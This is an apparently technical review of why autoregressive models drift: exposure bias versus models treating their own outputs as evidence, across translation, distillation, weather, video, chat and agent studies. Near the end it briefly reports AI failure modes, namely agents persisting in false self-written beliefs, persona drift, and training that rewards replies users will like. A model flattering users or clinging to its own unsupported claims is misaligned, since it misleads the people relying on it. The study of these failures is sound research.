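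Korakakis and Vlachos found that scheduled sampling made translation systems worse at continuing correct prefixes. Translation quality is commonly scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with a human translation. From German to English, a teacher-forced transformer scored 34.1 when it continued from its own words and 36.0 when it continued from the correct ones. With scheduled sampling, it scored 34.7 from its own words but only 29.8 from the correct ones. In all four combinations of language and network, systems trained with scheduled sampling scored 3.8 to 5.2 points lower from correct words than from their own. Korakakis and Vlachos call this forgetting, and they improved the results by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for correct prefixes. Huszár's formula also predicts a drop, because it mixes the right continuation with an average over unrelated ones.

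The small gain from scheduled sampling is not clean evidence for exposure bias, because a model that relies less on its own output also makes fewer false inferences from it. In the two-author example, scheduled sampling with ε = 0 would have the same effect as treating every token as an intervention, and both would lose the consistent style.

### Asking an expert

DAgger takes the next target from an expert. The developer first trains the learner on recordings and then lets it act. The expert says what they would do in each situation the learner reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner on the combined data, and repeats the cycle. This avoids the fault in scheduled sampling, because an expert who sees "good" will answer "morning", whatever text the learner started from.

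Counterfactual teaching, the method of Ortega and colleagues, adds a hidden variable that the expert knows. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The developer draws the hidden variable θ at random and shows it to the expert but not to the learner.
2. The learner predicts what the expert will do, and draws its own action from that prediction.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done. The loss is −log of the probability that the learner gave to this action.
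4. The learner's action, not the expert's, enters the history. The environment responds to it, and the learner also trains to predict the response.

The teaching is counterfactual because the loss depends on an action that nobody took. The learner chooses without seeing θ, so over many rounds its choices carry no information about θ beyond what it has already observed. Fitting this data therefore teaches the learner to treat its own actions as interventions. In prize-or-frog, it finds the frog after half of its choices, so it learns to expect the prize with probability 1/2.

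The methods differ most clearly when the model acts differently from the recorded expert. Suppose the expert opened box 2, reached in and found the prize. In training, the model opens box 1 instead. Box 1 is too dark to see into, so the model has to decide whether to reach in or try the other box.

Scheduled sampling keeps the recorded next step as the training target, so it trains the model to reach into box 1 and predict a prize there, even though box 1 holds the frog. No value of ε would help, because every record ends with a prize.

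With DAgger, an expert advises on the new situation, and the advice depends on what the expert knows. An expert who knows where the prize is will advise trying the other box if the prize isn't in box 1. One who has only the transcript, and assumes that somebody informed opened box 1, will advise reaching in, which puts the delusion into the training data. Counterfactual teaching prevents this by requiring an expert who knows θ, the prize's location. Over many rounds, the expert advises "reach in" half the time and "try the other box" half the time, so the model learns to give each a probability of one half. It doesn't learn where the prize is, because its input doesn't contain that information.

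### One root for two failures

The inconsistency of scheduled sampling and the impossibility of curing delusion with recordings have the same root. Neither Huszár nor Ortega and colleagues make this connection, but it follows from writing the two problems in the same terms. Let z be the model's action, y the action in the record, and o the recorded outcome. The model should learn the outcome of its own action, averaged over what θ might be:

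Σ P(θ) · P(o | θ, z)

Scheduled sampling puts z in the prefix and keeps the recorded outcome, so it teaches

Σ P(θ) · [Σ P(y | θ) · P(o | θ, y)],

where the inner sum runs over the expert's possible actions. The weights on θ are right, because the model chose z without knowing θ. But the outcome belongs to y.

The developer could instead switch to a recording in which the expert also did z. This teaches

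Σ P(θ | z) · P(o | θ, z).

Now the outcome is matched to the right action, but the weights are those for an expert who chose z knowing θ. In prize-or-frog, both formulas give the prize a probability of 1 instead of 1/2. Each recording shows what followed one action under one value of θ, and neither method can determine what would have followed a different action under the same θ.

If there is no hidden variable, a developer can take the missing outcome from another recording and get the right answer, which is in effect what teacher forcing does. Scheduled sampling fails even then. A hidden variable matters because it prevents the developer from using another recording this way.

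### On-policy distillation

For language models, the expert is now usually another model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model gives it feedback on that text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe this method as a response to the mismatch between fixed training examples and the histories a model encounters in use.

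*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* uses a version that goes only one token beyond the record. After each true prefix, the student samples four candidate tokens, and the teacher supplies the probabilities for what follows each one. This closely resembles scheduled sampling, except that the target after a sampled "good" is the teacher's "morning" rather than whatever comes next in the record.

In the full method, the student writes a whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes how an AI company does this. The teacher reads the student's answer and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token. The penalty for a token is

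log Q(token | prefix) − log P(token | prefix),

where Q is the student's probability and P the teacher's. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher gave it 1%, the penalty is ln 50, or about 3.9. If they agree, it is zero.

Thinking Machines Lab first trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts, after which the trained model scored 60% on a high-school mathematics contest. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% by training on more recorded answers would have taken two million prompts and between 9 and 30 times as much computation. The Qwen team had earlier reported 74.4% from on-policy distillation with 1,800 processor hours, against 67.6% from reinforcement learning with 17,920.

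These results suggest that exposure bias had considerably worsened the students' performance, but other things changed too. The recorded answers in the company's experiment came from a different teacher, and the loss was different. The figure for two million prompts is also an extrapolation. The penalty above, averaged over the student's own text, measures how much the student produces text to which the teacher assigns low probability. Teacher forcing instead penalizes a model for assigning low probability to things that people do write, even if the model has to spread some probability over nonsense to cover them. Huszár had argued in 2015 that generated text went wrong because of this feature of the loss, rather than because of unfamiliar prefixes. But the alternative loss requires the true probability of the generated text, which a teacher model can approximate but a collection of human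 texts cannot supply.

### When the baseline is stronger

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) found that much of the reported advantage of guiding students on their own text disappears when training on recorded answers gets equal care. They trained specialist teachers from a shared starting model, then trained students from that same model so that each student combined the teachers' skills. Some students learned from recorded answers and others from the teachers' guidance on text the students had written. The researchers kept only successful recordings and tuned each method separately.

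Starting from Qwen3-8B, all the methods recovered between 96.9% and 99.3% of the teachers' gains. One of the two test sets consisted entirely of tasks with many steps in a live environment, where compounding errors should do the most harm. Even on that set, on-policy distillation had no consistent advantage, and it used 23 times as much processor time as training on recorded answers. Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons. In the one closest to their own setting, the published scores were 31.2 for on-policy distillation and 25.7 for recorded answers. After tuning and filtering, the scores were 32.6 and 32.1.

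If unfamiliar prefixes caused many of the students' errors, practice with their own prefixes should have helped more than this. One reason it didn't may be that the teacher and student began as the same model, so the teacher's answers already resembled the student's. But when Xie and colleagues used larger teachers, which differed more from the student, the on-policy student recovered only 73.3% of the teachers' gains in the live tasks, while the student trained on recorded answers recovered 99.3%. The on-policy student did keep its other abilities better, losing 3.3 points on unrelated tests compared with the other student's 14.8.

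A large teacher may also be a poor guide to a small student's mistakes. To avoid this, *Backtracking When It Strays* stops the student when the teacher gives a step too low a probability, then returns to the last sound step. The teacher continues from there, and the training text consists of the student's mistake, a phrase that marks a change of mind, and the teacher's continuation. This improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average. Going back removes the mistake from the teacher's prefix, so the prefix contains neither unfamiliar text nor false evidence. The gain is therefore compatible with both exposure bias and auto-suggestive delusion.

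On-policy training can also help when the training examples themselves are faulty, which is a separate problem from both exposure bias and auto-suggestive delusion. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies learners that see an expert's behaviour in corrupted form. The paper proves that learning from recordings then becomes exponentially harder as the task gets longer, and that on-policy learning can avoid this.

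### What the teacher knows

In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher sees the same context as the student. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls this information-symmetric. The student is trained on its own prefixes, as correcting exposure bias requires, but the teacher reads those prefixes as if anyone could have written them. If the student guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper, a teacher that does not know the paper will also continue as though Maxwell wrote it, and will teach the student to do the same.

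In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, although the answer is zero because the ice cubes melt. The teacher, which could solve the problem, penalised the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what the student had already written. This shows that the teacher's guidance depends on accepting the student's text as a premise. It does not prove a delusion, since a good reader would also expect that answer after such working.

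This makes information-symmetric distillation a better test than most remedies. If it reduces drift when the teacher has no more information than the student, exposure bias is the more likely cause. But large teachers usually have more information. A teacher whose training data included the paper has information about its author that the student lacks, even if both receive the same prompt.

In the information-asymmetric version, the teacher also sees something hidden from the student, usually the correct solution. The teacher can be the same network as the student, with the solution added to its prompt. This is the closest that current practice comes to counterfactual teaching. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how much seeing the solution helps a 1.7-billion-parameter model continue from its own failed attempts. The model reached a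 correct answer in 77% of cases with the solution and 37% without it. When unrelated text replaced the solution, the rate was 32%, so the benefit came from the solution's content.

The student never sees the solution, so it cannot copy everything the teacher does. Let r be the hidden information. The paper proves that, with a loss of the teacher-forcing type, the best the student can do is

Q(next token | prefix) = Σ P(r | prefix) · P(next token | prefix, r),

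where the sum runs over everything that r might be. The paper treats this as a limitation, because it can make the student less certain. For a model prone to delusion, it is the cure. The student wrote its part of the prefix without seeing r, so its words add nothing to what the question reveals about r. P(r | prefix) therefore gives the same weights as treating those words as interventions. The experiment itself says little about delusion, though, because the solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem and is not hidden in the relevant sense.

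Other experiments found greater confidence instead of greater uncertainty. *DAPD* (2026) reports that a student trained by a teacher with extra information learns to make confident predictions without the information that would support them. The effect weakened when the researchers showed both models a full answer, so they attribute it to the difference in information rather than the quality of the teacher. *DOPD* (2026) likewise found that giving hidden information to only one of the two models helped slightly at first and did harm later. The choice of loss may explain part of the disagreement, since the one used by Thinking Machines Lab favours settling on one behaviour over spreading probability across several. A model learns a similar unsupported confidence from human text, by imitating the assurance of writers who have checked their claims.

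Another weakness is that imitating a teacher who acts on information the student lacks can produce provably poor behaviour, according to work reviewed in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026). In prize-or-frog, an expert who knows where the prize is never needs to peek into a box. A student imitating this expert would learn to be unsure where the prize is, but would not learn to peek.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a student can learn nothing from a perfect informed teacher. The student has to write a string of identical binary digits, and before training it chooses each digit at random. The teacher can see the last digit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that digit at every position. A string written by this teacher is always correct. But the student cannot see its last digit in advance, so the recommendation is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student already predicts those probabilities,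 so training changes nothing, and its success rate on ten digits stays at 1 in 512. Ordinary teacher forcing on the teacher's own strings would solve the task, because the student would learn to repeat its first digit. In this task, as with an author's style, it helps a model to treat its own output as a guide to what comes next.

### Why on-policy success proves little

On-policy training reduces exposure bias by training the model on its own prefixes, and it corrects false inferences by showing the model what actually followed its own actions. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates delusion in the limit, without any expert. In their padlock game, retraining removed most of the false confidence. They suggest that this is one reason training on a model's own outputs makes assistants more capable. The proof would hold even for a model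 whose predictions were perfect to begin with, but a real model that improves after such training may only have gained practice with its own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity. The model writes an answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. An answer that defends a wrong guess scores badly, so training can teach the model to recover from an unfamiliar prefix or to stop treating its guesses as facts. Teaching it to stop treating guesses as facts also requires a scorer with outside information. If raters don't know who wrote a paper, they may prefer an answer that consistently names Maxwell to one that names him and then retracts it.

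### Fixes that would discriminate

A more informative remedy would address only one of the two proposed causes. The simplest way is to reveal the hidden variable. Suppose a researcher inserts "we have cheeseburgers" into a snack-bar assistant's turn and then has a customer ask again. In one condition, the prompt includes the real menu, which lists only tacos. If delusion is the cause, the menu should remove most of the harm, because the model no longer needs the assistant's sentence as evidence. If exposure bias is the cause, the harm should remain or grow, because staff hardly ever misstate a menu that is in front of them. The researcher has to insert the sentence because an assistant that can see the menu would seldom make the mistake itself.

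A second remedy is to mark the model's own tokens, as Ortega and colleagues recommend. Markers alone would teach the model nothing, so a test would need two networks trained on the same mixture of expert records and their own attempts, both with real outcomes. Only one network's data would mark which actions were its own. Both networks would have the same coverage, so if exposure bias explains the drift, they should perform equally well. If half of the data in prize-or-frog came from the expert, the network without markers would learn to expect a prize 75% of the time after "box 1", while the network with markers would learn the correct figures: 100% when the expert chose and 50% when the network did. The contrast would be weaker with language models, because chat models already recognise some of their own text.

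Adding more training data of the same kind would also help tell the two explanations apart, provided that it introduces no new kinds of prefix. This is nearly impossible with ordinary text, because more text brings new rare words and new clues to what writers knew. It is possible in the five-armed bandit, where the expert's records already include every short history. Ten times as many records would reduce a network's prediction errors, and with them any exposure bias, but the network would still become more confident in an arm after pulling it itself, even without a reward.

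An experiment with on-policy distillation could compare the two explanations in real language models. Two copies of a student model would answer the same questions about facts they can neither know nor work out. Both would get the same practice with their own prefixes, but only one copy's teacher would see the facts. If exposure bias is the main fault, both copies should improve about equally at handling their own guesses. If delusion is the main fault, only the copy with the informed teacher should learn that a name it has just guessed may well be wrong.

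## Drift observed in chat systems, agents, video and weather models

Chat systems, agents, video models and weather models drift even when no experimenter has planted an error or chosen a hidden variable. Measuring this drift shows that it is real and how large it is, but seldom why it happens, because long runs differ from short ones in many ways at once. Weather and video models are the most informative cases because they build on their own output, as language models do, but their data hides less of what produced it. Nobody with private knowledge wrote the weather records, and the frames of a video show much of what determines the next frame. Errors can therefore compound in these models with little contribution from auto-suggestive delusion.

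### Weather forecasts

A machine-learning weather model takes the state of the atmosphere on a grid (temperature, wind and so on) and predicts the state a few hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next input. Training the model on single steps is a form of teacher forcing, because every input is a real past state.

Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, followed the errors of Microsoft's model Aurora over 168 hours. Their formula for how errors grow is easiest to read with a single number in place of the whole grid:

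eₜ ≈ (g + m) · eₜ₋₁ + n

Here eₜ is the error at step t, g is the factor by which the atmosphere magnifies a small difference, m is what the model's faults add to that factor, and n is the new error at each step. Only m corresponds to exposure bias. If g is 1.1 and n is 0.1, the error after a week of six-hour steps is 13.4 when m is zero and 32.7 when m is 0.05. Because weather is chaotic, even a perfect model would lose accuracy if the first measurements were slightly off, so growth in forecast error does not by itself measure exposure bias.

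To find out how much harm the feedback does, Cai and Lin had the model predict the weather at the target time in one step. Its error grew more slowly than with repeated steps. Part of that gap may not come from feedback, because a model making one long prediction can predict an average of the possible outcomes, which scores well although real weather seldom looks like an average.

They then trained the model on its own one-step predictions, with the real weather that followed as the target, and compared this with other remedies. The table gives the average air temperature error, in degrees, after seven days.

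| Training | Taiwan | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps from real states | 3.03 | 5.25 |
| Several steps in a row | 2.90 | 4.83 |
| Stored states from earlier forecasts | 2.73 | 4.57 |
| Random noise added to the inputs | 2.69 | 5.07 |
| The model's own one-step predictions | 2.61 | 4.76 |

Every remedy in the table helped, as exposure bias predicts, but around Taiwan random noise produced most of the gain, much as random words did in early tests of scheduled sampling. In Europe the model's own errors mattered more, since noise lowered the error by only 3%, compared with 9% for the model's own predictions and 13% for the stored states.

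Scheduled sampling takes its targets from the record, which is far less of a problem for weather models than for text models. A predicted weather state is a slightly wrong version of a real one, so the real weather that comes next is still the right target. If a text model samples "good" where the record has "thank", the recorded next word may no longer fit.

Training on several consecutive steps is the more common remedy. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that versions of its model trained on fewer steps did better at short range and worse at long range. According to the *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025), training on more steps improved longer forecasts but slightly worsened the six-hour one, and adding steps stopped helping after about seven. Part of the improvement came from blurring. A sharp feature in the wrong place counts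 as two errors, one where the forecast put it and one where it really was, and a blurred forecast avoids this double penalty. Lower error after multi-step training therefore doesn't always mean that a model is more robust to its own mistakes.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) notes that shorter time steps capture changes within a day but accumulate more error, because a forecast of the same length needs more steps.

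If the records omit soil moisture, a model could still treat a hot day it has just predicted as a sign of dry soil, and predict more heat. The gains from training on imperfect inputs suggest that exposure bias contributes to the error, but they do not rule out this effect.

### Generated video

Most current video models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in stages until a picture remains. The autoregressive ones generate a video in short chunks and use the earlier frames as the prefix. *Helios* (2026) reports that the colour statistics of drifting videos at first resemble those of normal videos, then shift sharply and stay unstable. Blur and noise can also build up. In examples from *StableWorld* (2026), videos collapsed when the scene stayed nearly the same and rarely did when it changed often, so the number of frames is not the only factor.

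In *Self Forcing*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on frames it had generated itself. The model generates a whole five-second clip, and the loss compares the distribution of such clips with that of a reference model or a set of videos. They also tested generating one compressed frame at a time instead of three (each covers several frames of the finished video). The clips stayed the same length, so the model had to reuse its own output more often. This change lowered the score on a standard quality test from 82.3 to 78.1 out of 100 when the model was trained with true frames as the prefix, but the score stayed at 84.3 when it was trained with its own frames. The network, the loss and the number of denoising stages were the same, which makes this a clear demonstration of exposure bias.

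Quality still declined when videos ran longer than the training clips. *Rolling Forcing* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) measured this decline in 30-second videos as the difference in picture quality between the first and last five seconds. *Trajectory Forcing* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) used the same measure with a different set of prompts.

| System | Drift measured by Liu and colleagues | Drift measured by Wang and colleagues |
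|---|---|---|
| SkyReels-V2 | 5.59 | – |
| Causal Forcing | – | 4.36 |
| CausVid | 2.18 | 2.72 |
| Self Forcing | 1.66 | 2.21 |
| Trajectory Forcing | – | 1.38 |
| Rolling Forcing | 0.01 | 0.56 |

One weakness of the measure is that a video that is equally bad throughout scores zero. Still, both studies found much less drift with Rolling Forcing, which also trains on five-second clips. It refines several neighbouring frames together before finalising any of them, and keeps the opening frames available as a reference. In tests by Liu and colleagues, drift rose from 0.01 to 5.53 when the same trained network generated one frame at a time, and to 4.63 when the opening frames were removed. How a system generates can therefore matter as much as whether it was trained on its own output.

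Wang and colleagues cite reports of colour shift and blur in models whose training already used their own generated frames, and conclude that the mismatch between training and use is not the only cause. *LongForcing* (2026) offers another explanation, that training on short clips leaves later frames unsupervised. It proves that two models can agree on every short stretch of a video yet never produce the same long video. For example, suppose one machine produces three coin flips with an even number of heads and another produces three with an odd number, with every allowed sequence equally likely. Any two neighbouring flips from either machine look fair and independent, but the machines can never produce the same sequence of three.

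*LongForcing* lengthened the practice runs from about 5 to 20 seconds. The drift score at 59 seconds fell from 67.5 to 31.9, and 72% of human judgements favoured the longer training, against 16% for the shorter. If exposure bias causes drift, drift should shrink as practice covers more of the video, as it did here. But the improvement was uneven, and 10 seconds of practice scored worse than 5 on a test with 30-second videos. Each length also had its own teacher model, so differences between the teachers could explain some of the results.

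Video does record people's choices. A camera operator may turn left because of a noise, and a player in recorded game footage may open a door because they know what is behind it. A model that generates the turn or the opening door could then predict that there is something to see, as in prize-or-frog. That prediction would change what happens in the video, but it would hardly blur the picture.

The cause of colour drift is less clear, because a model could infer a saturated style from a slightly oversaturated frame. But delusion alone would not change the average over many videos, and in *LongForcing* the compressed representation of the picture shifted in a common direction across 20 videos. This points to prediction errors or sampling settings rather than delusion.

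### Conversations that take a wrong turn

Unlike video models, chat systems train mostly on text whose writers knew things they left unstated. The best-known measurement of drift in conversation comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which split each of 600 instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic into fragments. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who revealed at most one fragment per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and later adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. A model that answers "three hours" before it learns about the melting has to correct its answer to five.

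Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the user gave the instruction in fragments over several turns than when the user gave it all at once. The rewording did little harm, since the models kept 95% of their original score when the user sent all the fragments as a list in one message. The number of turns alone did not explain the loss either. In a translation task where each turn added sentences that the model could translate separately, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as with the whole document.

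Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to distinguish ability from reliability. Scores in a model's best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. With the temperature at 0 for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o still had a gap of 30 points, compared with 3 points for single messages, so random sampling was not the main reason for the gap.

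A further test comes closer to isolating the effect of the earlier conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91 when it received all the fragments in one message and 59 when it received them turn by turn. When the user restated everything in a final message, it scored 77. That message held the same information as the single list, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from what preceded it. The earlier conversation includes the model's premature answers, but it also includes the user's scattered messages and makes the input longer.

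Laban and colleagues attribute the losses partly to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then relying on those answers. They suggest that long replies make it harder for a model to distinguish the user's requirements from its own assumptions. This resembles auto-suggestive delusion, with the user's wishes as the hidden variable. A model that treats its own guess as evidence gives too little weight to facts the user adds later, which is compatible with the fall in average scores. Exposure bias would also predict these losses if few training conversations contain a premature answer followed by a correction.

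Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a third explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the losses to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability, and report a method that reduces the losses in a range of models. If they are right, some of the losses arise before the model has written anything wrong.

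How often this happens outside the simulation is uncertain. Unlike real users, the simulated user never noticed mistakes, lost patience or changed its mind. Laban and colleagues think their setting was easier than real conversations, because the simulated user always supplied enough information in the end. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the loss may be a different size in current ones.

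### Agents that run for a long time

An agent is a model that acts through software tools, often for hundreds of steps. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Each task is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. Newer benchmarks such as *CEO-Bench* (2026) also test whether agents can manage long-horizon tasks.

A decline in such a test could come from a false belief that the agent itself wrote down. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a delivery has arrived, but writes that it has. It then tries to restock the machine and fails. If restocking fails 5% of the time when the goods are there and always when they are not, the probability that they have arrived should drop to 7%. But people who write that a delivery has arrived have usually seen it, so an agent that reads its own sentence as if the writer had seen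 the delivery might start from 99%. After the failure it would still be at 83%, and it would look for a fault in the machine.

A second failure would bring the figure down to 20%, so one careless sentence cannot explain why an agent keeps its belief through many failures. The agent would have to continue adding false observations, or ignore the evidence for some other reason. It may have lost track of the delivery date in a very long input, or a tool may have returned a misleading message. Exposure bias could also contribute. A business's final balance reflects the combined effect of all of these and ordinary bad planning.

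### Changes of persona

A shift in a model's character is harder to measure than a wrong answer, because it is sometimes what the user asked for. *The Assistant Axis* found the same pattern in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B as in Qwen, with different models playing the user. Gemma also shifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because users had asked for particular creative voices. Using several simulated users makes it less likely that one user's habits caused the pattern, but the users' messages still depended on the model's replies.

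Models can also drift in the opposite direction. One study reviewed in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* found that models gradually stopped behaving as the user had specified and returned to their default. Besides attention decay, the paper lists two possible causes, neither of which requires a model to treat its own words as evidence. Accumulating text may interfere with the original instruction, and training may reward replies that the other speaker will like.

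*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* discusses an explanation that involves a hidden author. On this view, developers have defined the assistant only loosely, like a fictional character with much left blank, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. If so, a few unusual sentences could shift the model's inference about who is speaking. This shift is a delusion only if the model wrote those sentences itself, because sentences from a distressed or philosophical user are real evidence about the kind of conversation taking place.

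The most extensive recent measurements come from *ContextEcho* (2026), which stopped recordings of long programming sessions at 12 points and asked the model 25 test questions at each. Another model rated how much the answers still sounded like an assistant, on a scale from 0 to 3. The study examined 57 sessions, one of them 1,242 turns long, and tested 23 models on a representative session. Drift was common, but its average size ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points, so some models hardly changed.

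All 23 models received the same recorded session, so most of them cannot have written the replies in it. Their drift on that session therefore cannot come mainly from compounding their own errors. It could come from the length of the input, the subject matter, or taking another model's replies as a guide to how the assistant speaks.
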